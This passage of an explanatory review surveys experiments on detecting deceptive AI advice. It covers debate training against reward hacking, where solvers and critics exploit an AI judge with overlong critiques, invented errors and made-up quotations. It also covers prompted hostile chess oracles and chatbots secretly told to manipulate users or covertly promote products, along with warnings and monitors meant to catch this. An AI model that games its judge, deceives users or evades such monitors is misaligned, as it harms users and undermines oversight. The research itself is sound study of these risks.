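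*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, dropped both of these features. The researchers trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model supplies the verdicts. The model chose its own answers, and the judge could also read the problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the researchers never updated it. The model in training belonged to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class and soon overtook the judge. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

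The study compared three formats. In the one-turn format, the judge read only a solution. The two-turn format added a critique, and the three-turn format also let the solver reply to the critic. The same model learned both roles. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

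#### Measuring the judge's reliability

When most solutions are right, a judge who accepts nearly all of them will have high accuracy, just like a person who blindly follows mostly good advice. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *TN* the number of incorrect ones it rejects, *FP* the number of incorrect ones it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that accepts solutions at random scores about 0. The researchers treat a fall in this score during training as the sign of reward hacking.

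#### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions included fake comments from the judge or a critic. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver kept most of what it had learned. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the key, although that gap was less than five points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has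 peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy holds up if they train past that point.

Slower training may also explain the stability. To keep two-player training from becoming erratic, the researchers made each update to the model a quarter as large, and only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems. Each step therefore trained the solver in a debate less strongly than the solver without a critic, which should by itself delay reward hacking. It is harder to explain the higher peak this way, or the researchers' preliminary finding that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave no benefit. Even so, a one-turn run at the slower pace would have made the comparison fairer.

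#### The critic's own reward hacking

The critic earned rewards for getting solutions rejected, whether they were right or wrong. In early trials with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues got useful results only after limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They believe debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also acknowledge that short critiques may leave out explanations the judge needs.

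In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later. A critic with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

Rewards also overrode instructions to mislead. The researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers, and at first these solvers did. As training went on, they began solving the problems correctly and reached about the same peak accuracy as the other solvers. Correct solutions were evidently an easier way for them to convince the judge.

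Kenton and colleagues prompted the misaligned critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. They paired it with a misaligned solver and a weakened judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. This made the judge less reliable, but the solver still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic. They call this a fairly mild test because the critic was following a prompt. A model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be harder to correct.

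The weakened judge was most reliable when the solver could answer the critic in a third turn, less reliable when it saw a critique but no reply, and least reliable when it saw only a solution. In the two-turn format the critic often bluffed, for example by making up quotations, and in the three-turn format the solver answered with accusations and emphatic text, so the improvement did not come from better conduct on either side. The third turn did not help the ordinary judge.

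#### Is the judge easier to learn than the subject?

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. Models rewarded for correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones, because part of what they had learned was specific to the training set. The gap was smaller for models that learned from the judge. The researchers conclude that learning to convince or exploit a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does. A judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while each problem may need different mathematics. This would help explain why reward hacking can overtake honest learning.

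The critic also had difficulty convincing the weaker judge of the truth, evidently even when it could tell that a solution was wrong. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do this reasonably well, but when they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the judge may have changed them too rarely.

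Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment from the same year by Wells and others. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve and judge most of them before training. The two experiments' results differ less than their main findings suggest, since the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed its judge until the researchers limited the length of its arguments.

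### Which judges benefit from a critic

If an AI judge's verdicts are to serve as rewards, a critic must first make them more accurate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or visual logic problem, a critic chose whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

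The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answer for themselves.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
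| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking the answers itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Because there were only five pairings, and these two factors were either both present or both absent, the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions, falling to 7.3 points in the first row when the judge had a simpler prompt.

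Most of the benefit came from judges catching more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right ones. The critics also erred mostly by agreeing with wrong answers rather than inventing faults in right ones. As a judge, however, Opus 4.5 tended to reject right answers when it saw no arguments, and the largest change in its verdicts with debate was that it accepted more of them.

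Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong answers more dangerous for training than rejecting correct ones, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. In the earlier formula, both errors narrow the difference between *t* and *f*, which weakens the incentive to be right. But a model can gain from making wrong answers more convincing only if the judge accepts some of them.

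In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a single critique produced almost all of the gain in the judges' accuracy, and further rounds of argument added nothing. This is compatible with the DeepMind experiment, where a third turn did help, because the solver and critic there had trained against a much weaker judge and the critic had learned to bluff. Elasky and colleagues' critics had not been rewarded for fooling the judge, so a reply had less to correct.

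## Tests on questions without an agreed answer

Almost every experiment described so far depends on an answer key. Even when people debated contested claims about COVID-19, the researchers could say which side was wrong. Nobody can write such a key for whether people have free will, whether it is right to kill one person to save five, or which of two untried research ideas will work. If an experimenter has a chatbot argue for one answer to such a question, that answer may be correct, and a judge who rejects it may be mistaken.

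An experimenter can get around this in at least three ways: plant a flaw in the reasoning instead of a false conclusion, give different people opposite advice, or use a game in which a computer can work out the best moves.

### Planting a flaw in the reasoning

Determinism is the view that earlier events fix everything that happens, including what people do. Here is a short argument about it:

1. If determinism is true, nobody is responsible for their actions.
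2. Determinism is false.
3. Therefore, people are responsible for their actions.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise covers only the case in which determinism is true. If determinism is false, people might still lack responsibility for another reason, such as their choices being partly random. The same mistake is easier to see in this argument: if it is raining, the street is wet; it isn't raining; therefore, the street is dry. The street could still be wet because someone washed a car there.

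A reader who spots the mistake has learned nothing about whether people are responsible for their actions, and can still believe, for better reasons, that people are responsible.

An equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through, can be harder to see:

1. Every law has a lawgiver.
2. The law of gravity is a law.
3. Therefore, the law of gravity has a lawgiver.

The first premise uses "law" to mean a rule that somebody laid down, while the second uses it to mean a regular pattern in nature. If the word has the first meaning throughout, the second premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If it has the second meaning throughout, the first premise has no obvious support. A religious believer and an atheist can agree on all this and still disagree about whether anyone is responsible for gravity.

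In such a test, the experimenter has to ask judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises, because that is what the answer key records. The control is the same argument with the flaw repaired. In the free-will example, the first premise would become "If determinism is false, people are responsible for their actions." The conclusion then follows, though a judge may well doubt the new premise.

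People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call **belief bias**. A good test therefore needs valid and invalid arguments on both sides. Suppose a test has one valid and one invalid argument for free will, and one of each against it. A judge who accepts both arguments for free will and rejects both against it will be right about two of the four, the same score as a judge who accepts everything.

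Belief shift is also useful here because an invalid argument gives no support to its conclusion. If people believe the conclusion more after reading the argument, the flawed reasoning has probably misled them, whether or not the conclusion is true. People can also err the other way and treat a bad argument for a claim as evidence against it. The experimenter would need a comparison group that sees the conclusion without the argument, since just reading a claim may change how people rate it.

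This method has two main limits. Charitable readers may fill in a missing premise without noticing, which makes the free-will argument valid. More seriously, philosophers often disagree about premises rather than logic. A valid argument with one subtly false premise would pass this test, just as some of the deceptive headline explanations counted as valid because they used invented facts as premises.

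### Opposite advice from the same system

Suppose half of people think a certain action is right. A chatbot argues for the action to one randomly chosen group and against it to another. Agreement rises to 65% in the first group and falls to 35% in the second. The 30-point gap shows that the chatbot influenced people, because only chance decided who heard which argument. At least 30 people in every 100 would have answered differently had they heard the other argument. If the question has one right answer, one of the groups moved 15 points away from it, even though nobody knows which.

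The gap alone does not show how many people would have agreed without any advice. If only 35% would have, the argument against the action had no overall effect, and the argument in favour accounts for the whole gap. Whether the argument in favour misled anyone would then depend on whether the action is right. Telling these cases apart requires a third group that gets no advice.

#### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

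Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT in various wordings whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, without being instructed to contradict itself. The researchers kept three answers on each side.

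They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans, who had to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. They attributed the advice to ChatGPT in half of the conditions and to an unnamed "moral advisor" in the other half.

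People's judgments moved towards the advice in both dilemmas, whichever source they thought it came from (*p* < 0.001 in all four comparisons). In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no significant difference, although the difference was close to significant in the bridge dilemma (*p* = 0.054).

When Krügel and colleagues asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without advice, 80% said yes. Yet the judgments people said they would have made without advice also differed according to the advice they had read. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

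The results cover only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify both the source and the direction of their advice. The researchers planned this exclusion in advance, but it may exaggerate the effect. People who later assumed that the advice had matched their own view would have passed this check if they had followed the advice and failed it if they had ignored the advice. The excluded people may also have paid little attention. If the advice did not influence them at all, a 30-point gap among the 41% would shrink to about 12 points among everyone.

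#### Adding a group without advice

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a comparison group that received no advice. Of the 111 Japanese adults in that group, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people read advice written by GPT-4, which eight students had rated to make sure that the arguments on each side were about equally persuasive. In the switch dilemma, the advice shifted people's judgments in both directions, as in the 50/65/35 example. In the bridge dilemma, it had no significant effect (*p* = 0.31).

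Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not change judgments that rest on strong negative feelings, or that Japanese people may resist this kind of persuasion more. The result may also differ from the American one because Ikeda analysed everyone's answers, not just those of people who remembered the advice.

In Ikeda's study, about 22% of people given no advice preferred a male surgeon with 20 years of experience to a female surgeon with 30. Advice to choose the man raised that share, but advice to choose the woman changed it little. Comparing only the two advised groups would have revealed a gap, but not that it came mostly from the advice to choose the man. However, the group given no advice took part in a separate survey a few weeks earlier, alongside several other questionnaires, so it was not a randomly assigned control.

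#### Conversations with two moral outlooks

A newer experiment used long conversations instead of a single message. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a rule against killing (deontology), and the other from an action's overall consequences (utilitarianism). Each participant discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two versions.

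Someone who refuses to harm one person to save others might care a great deal about rules or very little about consequences. The researchers separated the two with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, causing harm produces the best overall outcome, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to be worthwhile, so both outlooks reject it. If *r*₁ is the share of harmful actions that a person rejects when the outlooks agree, and *r*₂ is the share when they conflict, the standard formulas are

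utilitarian score *U* = *r*₁ − *r*₂

deontological score *D* = *r*₂ / (1 − *U*).

A person who rejects nine of the ten harms when the outlooks agree and four of the ten when they conflict has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a *D* of 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The formula for *D* divides by zero when *U* is 1, so the researchers excluded the few people who gave perfectly utilitarian answers.

Lyu and colleagues' first study followed 124 people. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, each in the direction of the model's outlook. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, about 40% and 25% smaller, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. They also take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. New dilemmas would have tested this better,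 because the follow-up used the same 20 that people had discussed with the model, and some may have remembered their answers.

The second study, with 274 Americans, included a randomly assigned group that did not talk with a model. Compared with this group, the utilitarian model raised people's utilitarian scores by 0.67 standard deviations, and the rule-based model lowered them by 0.75. The rule-based model also raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations, while the utilitarian model made no significant difference to them. The experiment therefore shows both patterns from the worked example, with the gap in utilitarian scores coming from both models and the gap in deontological scores coming mainly from the rule-based one.

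Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and compulsory organ donation, none of which the models had been told to promote. The researchers estimate that the rule-based model made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 by raising their deontological scores. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence that the scores shifted, because people with higher deontological scores may differ from others in ways that also affect their politics.

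#### Arguing against each person's own view

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 Japanese adults to judge the switch and bridge versions of the trolley dilemma, then showed each person a ChatGPT argument for the opposite judgment. In response, 32% reversed their judgment on the switch dilemma and 37% on the bridge dilemma. People who had been less confident at first were more likely to reverse, but general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

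The researchers recorded each person's first answer, so they could see who changed their answer. Group averages can hide these changes. If people start evenly split and a third of each side switches, the split is still 50/50. But if 75% start with the right answer and a third of each side switches, only 58% end up right, because more people switch away from the right answer than to it.

The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument, so it is unclear how many people would have switched anyway. The six-point scale also had no midpoint, so a one-point move across the middle counted as a reversal.

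Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave the same people opposing advice. For three months, 62 American military cadets trained with either a robot or a human advisor. They then chose among five ways of trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Their advisor recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The advisor then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Of the 30, 16 ended with their original answer. After the first recommendation, 49% of cadets with a robot advisor changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human advisor.

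The second recommendation therefore undid much, but not all, of the first one's effect. Every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, so the experiment cannot show whether they found the case for civilians more convincing or just followed the latest advice. Giving half of them the recommendations in reverse order would have separated these explanations.

The contradictions that Krügel and colleagues found in 2022 may also be getting less common. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known ethical dilemmas has become more utilitarian from one version to the next. If a chatbot gives everyone the same advice, it may shift the whole population in one direction. An experiment that gives people opposite advice can show that they can be influenced this way, but the 30-point gap does not predict the size or direction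 of a shift caused by consistent advice.

### Chess as a stand-in for missing expertise

A weak chess player cannot tell whether a grandmaster's advice is good, much as a layperson cannot judge an argument in a specialist field. But in chess, a strong program can check the advice afterwards.

#### The chess-oracle proposal

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021, first circulated in 2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues propose building two kinds of chess oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by sending messages. The friendly kind gives advice meant to help the player win, and the "anti-aligned" kind gives advice meant to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one is giving the advice. The odds are bad enough that the player would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow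 all of it.

The main measurement would be how low the chance of a friendly oracle can fall before the player stops listening to its advice. It would be worse if players could benefit from the advice only when that chance was at least 40% than if 20% were enough. The player could choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested, which would show whether the advice made a difference.

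The proposal also describes a case where an honest advisor can prove its honesty. A player must open two of many doors, one at a time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly advisor can identify itself by pointing to the great prize first, because a hostile one would never reveal it. Economists call this a **separating equilibrium**, where the two types behave differently and so reveal themselves.

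Now put a trap behind one of the empty doors that goes off only if the player opens that door second, and does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle can now afford to give away the great prize in order to earn trust. Suppose the small prize is worth 10 and the trap costs 1,000. If *q* is the probability that the oracle is friendly, following its second suggestion is worth

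10*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*),

which is positive only if *q* is above about 99%. One good piece of advice can't justify that much confidence if a hostile oracle would have given it too. The experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which correct advice seemed to make a later false argument more persuasive, suggest that people may not reason this way.

Miller and colleagues planned to train the oracles through millions of games between AI players before introducing humans. They note that a hostile oracle would need to understand both chess and human psychology, because its moves must look good to a person but turn out badly later. A friendly oracle would face a related problem, since the best move sometimes looks bizarre. They also warn that developers who outwit a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle a much more powerful system.

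#### Deception Chess

In late 2023, users of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, tried a simpler version with human advisors. A player took advice from three stronger players during a game against a chess program. Two of the advisors were secretly trying to make the player lose. Zane, who organised the first game and was its honest advisor, describes it in *Deception Chess* (2023).

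The player, Alex, won. Zane roughly estimated Alex's rating at 850 and the program's at 1,250. The standard rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 9% with that gap, so the advice probably helped despite the two liars. Alex said that it was easier to recognise a good move than to find one, and tried to judge the moves rather than the people suggesting them. Alex assigned a 70% probability to one of the liars being the honest advisor.

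That liar had planned to "be almost entirely honest, build trust, and betray him later", but the program played so badly that the game ended first. He invented a danger to Alex's queen to steer Alex away from the move that the liar thought was best. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game. Near the end, Zane recommended a simple winning sequence, but Alex refused it because it began by giving up a pawn, which looked like a trick.

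In the second game, a beginner named Max lost. A liar suggested capturing a rook in the corner, which left Max's queen undefended. The honest advisor insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was running short and Max took the rook immediately. Afterwards, he was sure about one of the liars, and once he learned there had been two, he identified the other with 90% confidence. A test based only on identifying the liars would have ranked Max above Alex, although Alex made better use of the advice.

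There were only two games, and one win is compatible with almost any underlying success rate (the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 99%). The games are therefore more useful for the problems they revealed than for their results.

Max had trouble with chess notation and the rules, and forum users disagreed about whether this spoiled the experiment. One argued that people who rely on experts in an unfamiliar field will be confused too, and that helping them is part of an honest advisor's job. Another replied that a beginner who mixes up the notation would lose even if every advisor were honest. Control games with three honest advisors would have helped settle this, but nobody played any.

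Other commenters objected to using chess. Given enough time, advisors can show the player what happens after each move, almost playing out the rest of the game. The player can also look back and see whose suggestions worked. Nobody can do either with an argument about free will, and it may take years to learn whether the advice behind a research project was good. One suggestion was to ask about a single move on which strong players agree but weak ones are unsure. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) built a similar test, in which readers had to judge a written debate about a fixed position without computer help, and preferably without moving the pieces.

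Even a well-run chess experiment would not show whether people who can handle dishonest chess advice can also handle dishonest arguments about ethics or research. Miller and colleagues suggest testing many games with different rules and different gaps in skill. If the same strategies worked in every game, there would be more reason to expect them to work elsewhere. However, most of the games they suggest have a definite score, which ethical arguments lack.

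## What protects people from a planted deception

In the experiments described so far, people resisted false arguments better when they learned how past advice had turned out, when an opposing debater answered the false side, and sometimes when several judges voted. Researchers have also tested simpler safeguards that developers could add to an ordinary chatbot: a warning before the conversation, an alert during it, a pause to make people think, or an argument for the other answer. But most of these tests measured only how well people resisted bad advice, which people can also do by distrusting all advice.

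### The cost of distrust

Suppose that people without any safeguard accept 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Safeguard A lowers these rates to 50% and 30%, and safeguard B lowers them to 78% and 30%. Both halve the success of deception, so an experimenter who ran only planted deceptions would rate them equally good. A verdict is correct if the person accepts a sound argument or rejects an unsound one, which gives these totals:

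| Safeguard | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Correct verdicts if 5% are unsound | Correct verdicts if 50% are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 78.0% | 60% |
| A | 50% | 30% | 51.0% | 60% |
| B | 78% | 30% | 77.6% | 74% |

If a safeguard loses *L* correct verdicts per 100 sound arguments and gains *G* per 100 unsound ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of unsound arguments is above

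*L* / (*L* + *G*).

This threshold is 30/60, or 50%, for A and 2/32, or 6.25%, for B, so even B does slightly more harm than good when 5% of arguments are unsound.

The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting an unsound argument does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the threshold falls to *L* / (*L* + *kG*). When *k* is 10, A is worth having above about 9% and B above about 0.7%. A blunt warning could therefore make sense for someone about to send their savings to a stranger but be a bad idea for someone checking a recipe.

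Planted deceptions reveal *G*, but only an honest control reveals *L*, and few of the experiments below have one.

### Warnings and labels

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether labeling a chatbot as AI reduces its influence (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults talk with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

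Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it added almost no new information because at least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked with an AI. This fits the earlier experiments in which attributing advice to an AI instead of a person made little difference.

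Showing people the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People in this group also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so the smaller shift wasn't due to leaving early. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so it isn't clear which of these mattered.

The chatbot was supposed to persuade with facts and evidence, so the disclosure may have prevented some sound persuasion. If the disclosure weakens good and bad arguments equally, it works like safeguard A and improves accuracy only when more than half of the arguments are unsound. The researchers also point out that a purpose disclosure depends on what the operator chooses to report. A dishonest operator could report a harmless purpose.

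Shorter warnings may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies with 3,208 people in total and concludes that a brief warning offers some protection. Both studies tested a general warning that chatbots can be persuasive and may present information selectively. The second added a version that also disclosed which side the model would take.

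In both studies, the model usually argued against the person's starting position. People who give extreme first answers often give milder ones the second time, whatever they have read, so the total change in their answers overstates how much the model persuaded them. This affects warned and unwarned people alike, so the comparison between them is still sound. But the topics were again political, so the studies can show that a warning reduces persuasion but not that it improves judgment.

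Shoppers were harder to protect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a shopper who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
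|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels nearly doubled people's accuracy in identifying the promoted books, to 35.1%. Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with a range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the warning and labels may have moderately reduced sponsored choices. Salvi and colleagues suggest that many people did not count openly labelled sponsorship as bias, which would explain why accuracy stayed low.

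It is unclear why disclosure halved political persuasion but hardly affected book choices. Perhaps people expect shops to promote things and don't see promotion as evidence that a book is bad. In the book experiment it wasn't, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were presumably as good on average as the rest. Someone who followed the chatbot's recommendation therefore lost little, unlike someone who believes a planted deception.

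### Exposing manipulation as it happens

A warning at the start doesn't help people decide which parts of a conversation to distrust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interface that marks manipulative replies as they appear. In the study, 488 Americans each asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on one of eight topics, while the model secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

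The 250 people in the control group had an ordinary chat. The other 238 also chatted normally until the model's third reply, when they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with marks on any earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic. From then on, each such reply had a small tag below it with the kind of pressure used. People could open the tag to see the highlighted wording, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed the number of tactics and aims found so far.

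Belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points out of 100 in the control group and by 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). That is a large effect for an interface that didn't tell people how to respond. However, Smith and colleagues used claims on which beliefs had shifted most in an earlier study, and offered people topics on which their belief and confidence were low. These choices left a lot of room for persuasion, and so for DISARM to reduce it.

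Both groups talked with the manipulative model and neither with an honest one, so an interface that simply put people off the chatbot could have produced the same 78%. People using DISARM rated the model and its advice lower on all ten measures, including accuracy and helpfulness. The model deserved low ratings, so this does not show that people became too suspicious, but some of the distrust seems to have spread to AI in general. After the researchers revealed the deception to everyone, the DISARM group's belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests at heart had fallen further than the control group's (*p* = 0.002).

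The tags were also more reliable than a real product's would be, because they came from the model's own plan for each reply. An AI classifier given only the text agreed with human annotators hardly more often than chance. A real detector would sometimes mark honest advice as manipulative. The experiment could not measure how people would react to that, but it could have if some participants had been given an honest model with occasional false tags.

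People in the DISARM group showed no resistance to the model in 40.5% of messages, challenged the substance of its advice in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Those who more often went along with the model tended to shift further towards its aim (*r* = 0.28). But the analysis included messages sent before the first notice and left out the control group, so it can't show whether the tags made people argue back more.

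#### A monitor that makes mistakes

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic monitor, which had to detect manipulation from the text. An animated dog beside the chat barked when a classifier, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, flagged one of five "dark patterns": flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in unrequested topics and encouraging something harmful.

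The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation. The chatbot gave 28 replies, 10 of which the researchers had scripted to contain a dark pattern, each followed by a choice. Participants could also flag any reply they found suspicious. Some groups got a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, while others got alerts during the chat. In one version of the briefing, people also had to write their own example of a manipulative message. In one version of the alerts, they had to write an answer to the dog's question before continuing.

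| Group (30 people each) | Followed the AI's steering | Flagged scripted manipulation | False alarms per person | Manipulative replies missed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% | – | – |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Briefing and written example | 59.3% | 10.7% | – | – |
| Alerts | 53.7% | 4.3% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Alerts and written answers | 63.0% | 0.7% | 3.8 | 1.1 |

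Only the alerts without written answers significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering (*p* = 0.004 after correction). In the clearest example, the chatbot favoured the lower-rated and more expensive of two real hotels. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these alerts.

Most of the other choices were less clear-cut. In the flattery condition, for example, the chatbot complimented the user's taste and then made one suggestion. The suggestion may be good even if the compliment is manipulative, so declining it doesn't show better judgment. The conversations also included choices after neutral replies, which could have served as an honest control, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues left these out of their compliance rate. If people with alerts also turned down more of the neutral suggestions, the 18-point reduction would partly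 reflect general suspicion.

People rarely flagged anything, and 80% of them never flagged a manipulative reply. Those who had just seen an alert had little reason to report the same reply themselves, so they may have noticed the manipulation without flagging it. This makes compliance a more useful measure here than flagging.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. People in the alerts group saw about 13 alerts each, roughly a third of them on replies scripted as neutral. Human coders found a dark pattern in only about 2% of the supposedly neutral replies they checked, so most of these alerts really were false alarms. The monitor flagged about 23% of the 18 neutral replies and 87% of the 10 manipulative ones. If only 5% of replies were manipulative instead of 36%, the same monitor would produce about 4 correct alerts and 21 false ones per 100 replies. Users would soon ignore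 the alerts or distrust a lot of good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with a wearable fact-checker that helped people tell true from false, but pushed them away from accurate information when the device was wrong.

The briefings may have helped more than the main analysis suggests. Neither briefing differed significantly from no help (*p* = 0.073 for each), but with 30 people per group the experiment could miss a moderate effect. Pooling the two groups gives a drop of about 12 points, which would be unlikely by chance (*p* ≈ 0.004), though the researchers did not plan this comparison.

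Some outside evidence suggests that briefings need not create general distrust. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that exposure to weakened forms of manipulation helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them distrust everything. In another five studies, with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the tactic. It helped them separate truth from falsehood only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this research used static material such as social media posts, so the findings may not apply to a chatbot that adapts what it says.

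### Making people think first

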